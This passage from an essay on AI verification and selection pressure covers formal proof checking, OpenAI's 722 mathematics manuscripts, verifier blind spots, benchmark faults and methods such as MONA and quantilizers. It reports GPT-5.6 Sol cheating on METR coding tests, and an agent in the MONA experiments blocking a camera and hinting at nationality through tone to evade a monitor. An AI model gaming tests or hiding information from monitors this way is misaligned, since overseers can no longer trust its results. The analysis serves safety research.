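A proof checker largely avoids the problem of measuring f. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so an invalid step fails however persuasive the prose around it is. This reliability comes from the kernel's design, and a longer proof only takes longer to check. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) presents formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. Most of the remaining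 risk is that someone may have stated the theorem wrongly in Lean. FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for such errors by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

### Three systems that pair a model with a check

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which the company described in *Nature* in December 2023, is an early example and now mainly of historical interest. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. Take a grid whose points have eight coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 points. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where lines wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians want to know how large one can be. FunSearch worked as follows:

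1. A person wrote a short program that builds a cap set by adding one point at a time, and an evaluator that checks the result and counts its points. The person left one function for the system to write, the function that decides which points to try first.
2. FunSearch chose earlier versions of this function, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt. A language model trained on code then wrote a new version.
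3. The evaluator ran the new program and discarded it if it crashed, took too long or produced an invalid set.
4. FunSearch stored the surviving programs with their scores in several separate groups. From time to time it replaced the weakest groups with programs from the stronger ones.

After millions of samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known had 496. A cap set has no three points on a line, and any two points determine the third point on their line. A computer can therefore confirm the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. This takes a moment and doesn't require trusting the language model.

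AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the same kind of loop on whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. The generator is a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles the new code and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to its database. It also keeps some variety in features such as program length, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

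DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions. In its first tests on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method for such matrices, based on a 1969 algorithm, used 49. A computer can confirm that the new method is correct by multiplying out the algebra.

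Feedback makes these searches much more powerful than best-of-n. Suppose a result requires six improvements, and the model finds each one in a tenth of its attempts. A single draw contains all six with a probability of one in a million, but a system that keeps each improvement when it appears needs only about 60 samples. Using 60 samples this way makes the result more than 500,000 times as likely as it is in a single draw, whereas best-of-60 makes it at most 60 times as likely. The same is true of a harmful program if the evaluator happens to reward each step towards it. A limit on the number of samples therefore no longer anchors such a system, and nearly all the protection comes from the evaluator.

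Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean as the evaluator and also trains on the results:

1. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into tens of millions of formal statements in Lean. A mistranslated problem could still serve for practice, because Lean can check a proof of whatever the statement happens to be.
2. For each statement, a neural network proposed a step of a proof. Lean either rejected the step or applied it and returned what remained to be proved.
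3. A search program used the network's estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend.
4. When a proof was complete, the network trained on it, which made similar steps more likely in future.
5. For the hardest problems, the system generated large numbers of variants of the problem, learned from the ones it could prove or disprove, and returned to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof proved three of the six, spending up to three days on some of them. The geometry system AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language without tools, and former medallists graded its answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*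 (2025). People can easily grade six answers, but grading hundreds of research papers would be much harder.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a large test of verification because only some of its 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported a lower share at release, 127 of 372 problems, or 34%. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs.

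Some of the most famous results have no Lean proof. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University examined 38 prominent families of results as they stood on 11 October. The table lists a few of them.

| Claimed result | Lean proof of the main claim |
|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture, on the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to some problems | Yes |
| A theoretical speed-up of matrix multiplication (exponent at most 2.25) | Yes |
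| The irrationality exponent of π, a measure of how closely fractions can approximate it, is 2 | Yes |
| The Mahler conjectures, on the volumes of convex shapes | Symmetric case only |
| No algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| The Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects (CM abelian varieties) | No |
| The Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions | No |

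Xie labelled 19 of the 38 families as having a formal proof of the main result, but did not run Lean on any of them. Safal Aryal compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects for *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). This is independent evidence that the code works outside OpenAI, although the study aimed to measure the structure of the proofs, not to audit the theorems. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean accepts a valid proof even if it is clumsy in this way.

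Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

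The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean works, but it is weak evidence because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. If 58% of the results lacked Lean proofs, a mistake occurring at random would affect that group more often than not. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

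Outside checking of the rest has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean. By late November, according to Infobae, OpenAI had corrected more manuscripts for flaws that invalidated their conclusions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

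thezvi argues that verification must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. That argument was made within days of the release, when hardly anyone could have read papers of more than 100 pages with care. It will carry more weight if the number of errors stays low for a year.

A formal proof also covers only the statement in the code. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that one manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but its Lean version omits the requirement, which OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. The proof of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September, which is separate from the 722 manuscripts, has a similar mismatch. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean code with the paper and concludes that the code does not guarantee the paper's argument. Anders Hansen of the University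 of Cambridge, who led that work, nevertheless believes that the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If he is right, the verifier accepted a valid proof that the paper describes inaccurately.

### What these cases have in common

All these successes began with a precise definition of success, such as a larger cap set or a theorem in Lean. Writing one can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided it towards valid solutions. This work has to be done before the odds formula can be used, because f is undefined until somebody has decided which outputs are bad.

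The check was also quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. When useful outputs are one in a million and the system has no feedback to guide it, the developer must run about a million checks to find one. At one cent each, they cost €10,000. At €1,000 each, a modest price for a laboratory test, they cost €1 billion, the full value of the drug design in the earlier example. A referee who needed a week for each candidate would take about 19,000 years to check them all.

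Finally, the outputs do nothing until someone uses them. Lean can reject a false proof before anyone relies on it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are slightly riskier because their evaluators have to run unfamiliar code, but a developer can isolate the computer that runs it. An agent that sends emails or moves money as it works acts before the verifier can check its actions, unless the developer makes it submit each one for approval first.

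Proofs and cap sets have a very low d, so these successes are good evidence that verifiers can find rare useful outputs but weak evidence that they can stop dangerous ones. Drug design has a higher d, and its conclusive check is to give the drug to people. A developer can screen a million molecules with a model that predicts toxicity, but the prediction is another proxy score, and the model's false-accept rate for unfamiliar molecules is hard to measure without trying them.

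## What can a verifier miss?

A verifier's false-accept rate depends on which outputs it judges. Developers usually measure the rate on ordinary outputs, drawn from the prior or from a fixed test set, and then use the verifier to judge whatever a search turns up. The false-accept rate on those search results can be much higher than the measured rate, because a verifier tends to make the same mistakes every time and a search can find them.

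### Why a low average rate is not enough

Suppose a verifier passes one in 100,000 of the dangerous outputs that the prior produces. Its errors could be random, in which case a second inspection would catch nearly all of them. But it could also have this error rate because it always passes one particular kind of dangerous output, which makes up one in 100,000 of the total. In that case, repeating the inspection would catch none of its errors.

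To see how a search affects each verifier, sort the dangerous outputs into kinds. Let wₖ be the share that belongs to kind k, and fₖ the probability that the verifier passes an output of that kind. Then

false-accept rate = Σ wₖ × fₖ.

A search can change the shares wₖ. The careless verifier has the same fₖ for every kind, so its rate stays at one in 100,000 whatever the search does. The consistent verifier has an fₖ of 1 for one kind and 0 for the rest, so its rate equals that kind's share, which a search could raise from one in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

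Independent draws from the prior do not change the relative shares of dangerous and useful outputs, so a system that samples until something passes gets the same odds with either verifier. Training on the verifier's decisions can change these odds. Suppose that on each of 1,000 tasks, a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the task and a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the verifier's blind spot. A million draws per task give about 1,000 solutions and one false accept in total. The developer then trains the model on everything the verifier accepted.

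A solution to one task may help little with the next, but an output that exploits a blind spot in the verifier may work on every task. If training makes the exploit 10,000 times as likely and doesn't make solutions more common, there will be ten exploits for each solution, and exploits will make up about 91% of what the verifier accepts. Real training would usually make solutions more common too, which would lower this figure. A developer who measured the verifier again on the original model's outputs would still find a false-accept rate of one in 100,000.

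### Correct outputs that are not safe

*W13 Review*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides, states, "You can only verify what you have specified." An output is *correct* if it meets its specification. It is *safe* if using it does no unacceptable harm, whether or not the specification mentions that harm. A wrong proof is incorrect but usually safe. A drug that cures a disease but damages the liver ten years later is correct under a specification that mentions only the cure, but it is unsafe.

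Even a verifier that never misjudged correctness would pass outputs with harms that the specification leaves out. To catch such a harm, the developer would have to know about it and add it to the specification.

| Output | What the check covers | Harms it leaves unchecked | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | A wrongly stated theorem; harmful uses of a true one | Writing the statement and proof in formal code |
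| Program that passes its tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Behaviour on other inputs, security holes, side effects | Designing good tests |
| Biological or chemical design | Effects that a model or laboratory test measures | Rare, delayed or unmeasured effects; misuse | Laboratory work, trials and waiting |
| Long-term plan | Whether the steps look sensible and lead to the stated goal | Later consequences and unforeseen reactions | Expert time, and years before anyone sees the result |

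A proof checker covers its specification most completely, because it only has to follow steps that someone else has spelled out. A commenter on John Wentworth's forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) makes a similar point about software. No method can decide, for every program, whether it computes a given function, but checking a purported proof that it does is easy. Someone still has to formally specify everything the program should do, which can take as much work as writing the program.

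A proof checker cannot assess what people will do with a theorem. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption in use today, and Lean would accept a valid proof that the method works, just as it would accept any other valid proof.

Tests cover much less of a program's behaviour. The Waterloo slides show a program with a section that runs only when a hash of the input (a scrambled number computed from it) equals 10. If the hash can take about 4.3 billion values, a million random tests have a 0.02% chance of running that section. If none of them runs it, the tests would pass even if the section deleted every file. The slides compare methods, from testing to deductive proof, by the effort they take and the assurance they give.

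A laboratory test of a drug or other chemical product measures only the effects somebody chose to measure. Even among those effects, detecting rare harms takes large trials. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no case, and ruling out a reaction that common with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 patients. If a harm takes ten years to appear, adding patients to a shorter trial does not help detect it.

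The cost also determines who can check. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. Most buyers have no laboratory, so they can only take the supplements and see how they feel.

Long-term plans are the hardest of the four to check. A reviewer can judge whether the steps are lawful, affordable and likely to reach the stated goal, but what the plan might make possible later is much harder to judge. One commenter under Wentworth's post suggests that deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may resemble the problems in PSPACE, a class that includes working out whether a player can force a win in certain games, where the checker has to consider every reply at every stage. If events could go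 either of two ways at 20 points in a plan, the plan has about a million possible courses, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need two years without a break.

### Cheating on software tasks

Software tests are the best place to measure these errors, because developers run them constantly and can inspect the results. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

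METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
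|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The highest is roughly what a developer would get by trusting the scores alone, and it is about 24 times the lowest. A few successes on the longest tasks can move the horizon a great deal, so this ratio is not a false-accept rate.

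After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks, so it must have marked every attempt on those tasks as cheating. This is what one would expect if false passes matter most where honest solutions are rarest. It is the most worrying part of the result for anyone hoping to use a verifier to find superhuman outputs, because those outputs are the rarest.

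There is less evidence about what reduces cheating. METR believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat, but it doesn't present this as a measured result. METR caught these attempts by looking for cheating as well as recording scores, so a second check helps, but its figures include only the cheating it detected.

A second check is likely to lose its value if developers train against it, because training then favours cheating that the check cannot detect. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal teams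 had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

### Good answers that tests reject

A verifier can also reject useful outputs, which lowers a, the share of useful outputs that it passes. Software tests do this surprisingly often. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. The model is given a description of the problem but not the tests that check its fix.

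For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company went back to 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the description did not require. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed.
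- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Overly strict tests should be less common among those, though, because o3 solved them consistently.

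On a problem like the one with the unmentioned function name, a is close to zero, and drawing more samples mostly produces more good fixes that fail the tests. Some of the SWE-bench Lite issues that Brown and colleagues could not fix with 250 samples may have been like this. The success rates on those issues would then partly reflect the tests, and good solutions would be less rare than they seem.

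Tests that reject good answers can also pass a model because it has seen the expected one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed knowledge of the later software release that contained the real fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Passing a problem the model has already seen is weak evidence of ability.

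The audit concentrated on problems that o3 failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad answers. OpenAI later looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Investigator agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and put the number at 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

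The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which pass incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents' review found it in only 4.1%. If the engineers are right, the AI-assisted review missed more than half of the overly lenient tests, which are the more dangerous kind of fault when outputs can do harm.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it after finding that some models passed without solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

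### Grading open-ended research

Open-ended research has no test suite, so people have to judge it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

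They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help but drew broad conclusions from small, poorly chosen experiments. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

The agents also had AI reviewers. The one built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these rejections do not establish its accuracy, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. That reviewer's false-accept rate would be zero, but a would also be zero, so it would be useless for finding good papers.

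The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers rated far less favourably. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that consults several verifiers can therefore end up relying on the most lenient one, even when it is not trying to cheat.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they read the agents' logs and code. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. This is some evidence that a second check within the same system works on ordinary mistakes.

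The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Such grading takes experts days, so the experiment covers only two papers. It also provides little evidence about how people would judge a superhuman result, since neither agent produced one.

### Is checking easier than producing?

These measurements are relevant to an older dispute among alignment researchers about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. If it is, people may be able to supervise systems that are better at the work than they are.

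Leike thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play as well themselves, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours for four people to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he extends the claim to academic research in general, including alignment research.

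Kirgis and colleagues cite the same NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, as evidence against peer review. They report that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is consistent with 77% agreement, because if each committee accepts a quarter of all papers, one would reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that chose at random would agree on 62.5% of papers, so 77% is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting papers that were good enough for a talk, which suggests that people recognise outstanding work more reliably.

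Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He writes that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who, in Christiano's summary, believes people could not verify an AI system's proposals for decisive action against the risks of AI, including its contributions to alignment research. Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

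Wentworth argues that the optimists' intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased selection of problems. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are very hard to find. This shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

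A critic in the comments replied that a supervisor can send back any program that is too hard to check. A defender of the post answered that this is unreliable against an adversary, who will look for outputs that fool both the verifier and the supervisor. In the defender's view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake.

The critic thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. Security flaws in software are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, and AI systems could point them out. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Another commenter objected that fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain.

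Whether a meaningful chance of detection is enough depends partly on what the developer does after a rejection. Suppose a check independently catches each harmful output 90% of the time. If the developer keeps asking for another attempt and the system submits 20 harmful outputs in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. If the developer stops to investigate after the first rejection, the chance is 10%. Neither figure would hold if the check consistently missed some kinds of harmful output.

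Formal results mostly support optimism about verification. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking them. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that a verifier that can tell whether an unfinished text could still succeed may make an intractable search manageable. But both results concern properties that someone has already defined, and much of the difficulty with research and long-term plans is deciding what to check.

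In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing. A commenter objected that the two claims are completely different. A reply defending the post argued that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people need it to survive and cannot easily verify it.

Checking has to be easy in absolute terms to select rare outputs, because finding one useful output may take a million checks. By Leike's figures, a million reviews would take as long as writing 12,000 papers.

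In the same 2022 post, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise as hard as possible. So even if checking is easier than producing in almost every domain, a fixed check can still fail if a system searches long enough for outputs that pass it. Christiano is most hopeful about training against a reward function that becomes more capable along with the system.

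## Can developers anchor each step, or move the anchor, instead of loosening it?

If an unlimited search can defeat any fixed check, a developer might try to get superhuman results from mild selection. One way is to anchor each step of a task separately, so that the system reaches an extraordinary result through many ordinary actions. Another is to retrain the model on its best checked outputs after every round of selection, so that once-rare results become ordinary. In both cases, each departure from the prior looks small, but the total can become enormous.

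### Many ordinary steps

The case for anchoring each step is that extraordinary work often consists of unremarkable steps. Suppose a project takes ten steps, and at each one a person would choose the right action one time in a hundred. A person would then complete the whole project one time in 10²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks whole projects can raise this to at most one in 10¹⁸. Applying the same q to each step can complete the project every time, if the score ranks the right action first at each step. It can also complete a harmful ten-step plan every time, if the score favours that plan.

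The difference arises because the caps multiply. Over T steps,

Q(y) ≤ P(y) × (1/q)ᵀ.

With q = 0.01 and 100 steps, the combined cap is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. KL divergence adds across steps, so at up to 4.6 nats per step, the whole task can use up to 460 nats. Cohen and colleagues found that a budget of only 20 nats was enough to keep a teacher silent.

The LessWrong participant who doubted that a quantilizer could cure cancer also argued, without the arithmetic, that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not a 99th-percentile policy. Suppose a project's quality is the sum of the quality of 100 independent steps, each normally distributed among people. A project at the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If every step is at the 99th percentile, the project is 23 standard deviations above the average, and no person would ever produce it. The participant concluded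 that a quantilizer applied to each step loses its usual guarantee, although moderation at each step might have other benefits that nobody understands yet.

To keep a total cap of one million over 100 steps, a developer would have to cap each step at about 1.15. The system could then discard only the worst 13% of actions at each step. With 1,000 steps, it could discard only the worst 1.4% each time, which is close to plain imitation.

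Under stronger assumptions, anchoring each step does give a useful limit. Suppose every harm results from a single step, and let c be the most harm that a person would be expected to cause in one step from any situation the system reaches. Then

expected total harm ≤ T × c / q.

If c is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, 100 steps at q = 0.01 carry a risk of at most 1%, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. But c has to hold in every situation the system reaches, including situations no person has been in. Buying a few shares in a company is harmless, but enough small purchases give the buyer control. People in the training data have seldom owned 49% of a company, so the prior is a poor guide to what a careful person would do next.

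A commenter in another forum discussion thought quantilization was safe as long as it amounted to a slightly lucky imitation of a human. The commenter warned that repeating it at every step might soon produce an unaligned intelligence that acts by picking whichever human-like behaviours serve its purposes.

A developer could also limit how far the system strays from the situations people usually get into. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites research that does this by anchoring the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a system visits each situation. This anchor would detect the growing shareholding even if each purchase looked ordinary. But a superhuman discovery is also a situation people hardly ever reach, so a tight limit would exclude it too.

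### Human approval for each step

Instead of capping the probability of each step, a developer can ask an overseer to judge it. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, takes its name from "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards it expects later, so it reinforces any early action that makes later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each action only on

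immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from what happened afterwards.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward by taking two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same reward signals.

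| Task | Result of ordinary reinforcement learning | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Correct but very simple tests, and poor code that passed them | Lower reward in training, but better code on hidden tests |
| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide using the rewritten text | Rewritten text that hinted at nationality through its tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
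| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in a second block | The agent pushed in one block |

The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. The third took place on a simple grid and allowed longer plans.

In the loan task, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none. Yet the agent with ordinary training described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, and then used the difference in tone to decide. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance stayed the same, and was about the best possible without using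 nationality.

Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, rather than on its result. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model finished each application, and the researchers used the result as the approval signal. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through its tone, and the hacking came back. The safest but most restrictive form of approval rewards only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. The researchers expect that the overseer can often judge whether a step is useful without being able to carry out the plan.

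This gives MONA an advantage over an amplification cap. An expert may approve a step that people almost never think of if the agent's explanation makes its purpose clear. The paper proves that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each step, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn useful steps that its overseer fails to appreciate. The MONA paper says that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with this method, because the move's foresight surprised human experts. The agent does not learn strategies that the overseer cannot understand, whether they are brilliant or harmful. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because the possible harm from strange strategies was still limited.

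MONA also gives no numerical limit on risk. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. The overseer can make false accepts, like any other verifier, and the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is. The agent may also find a multi-step hack by luck if the overseer approves the set-up steps for some other reason.

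Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that most methods of limiting optimisation have not been tested in frontier systems. It names myopic training with approval as the notable exception, but adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval. When the original researchers added noise to the approval signal in the grid task, a slightly longer planning horizon made up for it without bringing back the hack, so approval does not have to be perfect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces exact approval with classifiers that learn to predict it, which is closer to real oversight. But a grid with two blocks is still very different from the day-long programming tasks in METR's tests.

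### Retraining on selected outputs

To move the anchor, a developer draws outputs from the prior, keeps the best tenth that also pass a check, and trains the model on them. The trained model becomes the prior for the next round. After R rounds, the cap relative to the original prior is

(1/q)ᴿ.

Ten rounds at q = 0.1 can make an output ten billion times as likely. If the score stays the same and training copies the selected outputs' distribution exactly, the result is the same as that of a single quantilizer with q at one in ten billion. The single quantilizer needs about ten billion draws for each output it returns, while the repeated version needs only ten draws for each output it keeps. The number of draws therefore no longer limits how far the system can move.

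Each round can also look safe on its own. Suppose a dangerous output has a prior probability of one in ten billion, the score ranks it first, and the developer draws 10,000 outputs per round. Someone who inspected every output from the first five rounds would have about a 1% chance of seeing the dangerous one. It would probably appear around the seventh round, and by the end of the tenth the model would produce nothing else. This assumes that training makes an output more likely before it is ever sampled, as it could if the output resembles others the developer kept.

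A check in each round can prevent this if its errors are of the right kind. If the check passes a share f of the dangerous outputs, then after one round

probability of a dangerous output ≤ d × f / q.

With f = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the check removes as much danger as selection adds. If the check's mistakes are random, the limit is still d after ten rounds. But if the check always passes the same tenth of dangerous outputs, it removes the other nine-tenths in the first round and nothing after that, so the limit after ten rounds is a billion times d.

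AlphaProof trains on its own proofs in much this way. Lean always rejects invalid steps, so invalid proofs do not accumulate in the training data, however far the model moves from human text. For outputs without such a check, new judgements in each round may help. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that, in earlier research, repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce over-optimisation, with diminishing returns. A consistent blind spot could be one reason the returns diminish.

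A commenter on the 2022 post about quantilizers and generative models proposed a gentler version. The developer would keep asking the model for the research of a pretty good biologist and feed its outputs back into its training. The level of research that counts as "pretty good" for the model would then drift upwards, without the model ever having to imitate a biologist better than any who exists. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer.

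The post's author replied that a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating a person to imitating a deceptive AI, and would at least be better than asking for a superhuman model directly. But the author did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from the median human to a very dangerous misaligned model. Keeping the change between rounds small does not limit the total change, which supports this doubt.

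### Recursive quantilizers

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considered a more ambitious version in which the standard of judgement improves as well. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) applies quantilization to whole question-answering systems instead of single outputs. People can ask these systems for answers, and also for a score to judge other systems by and for a safe prior to draw other systems from. The procedure is:

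1. People supply the first prior over systems and the first score. A quantilizer selects from the top fraction q.
2. The developer trains a model to approximate the distribution of selected systems.
3. The developer draws two systems from this model and asks one for the next score and the other for the next prior. A quantilizer selects again.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

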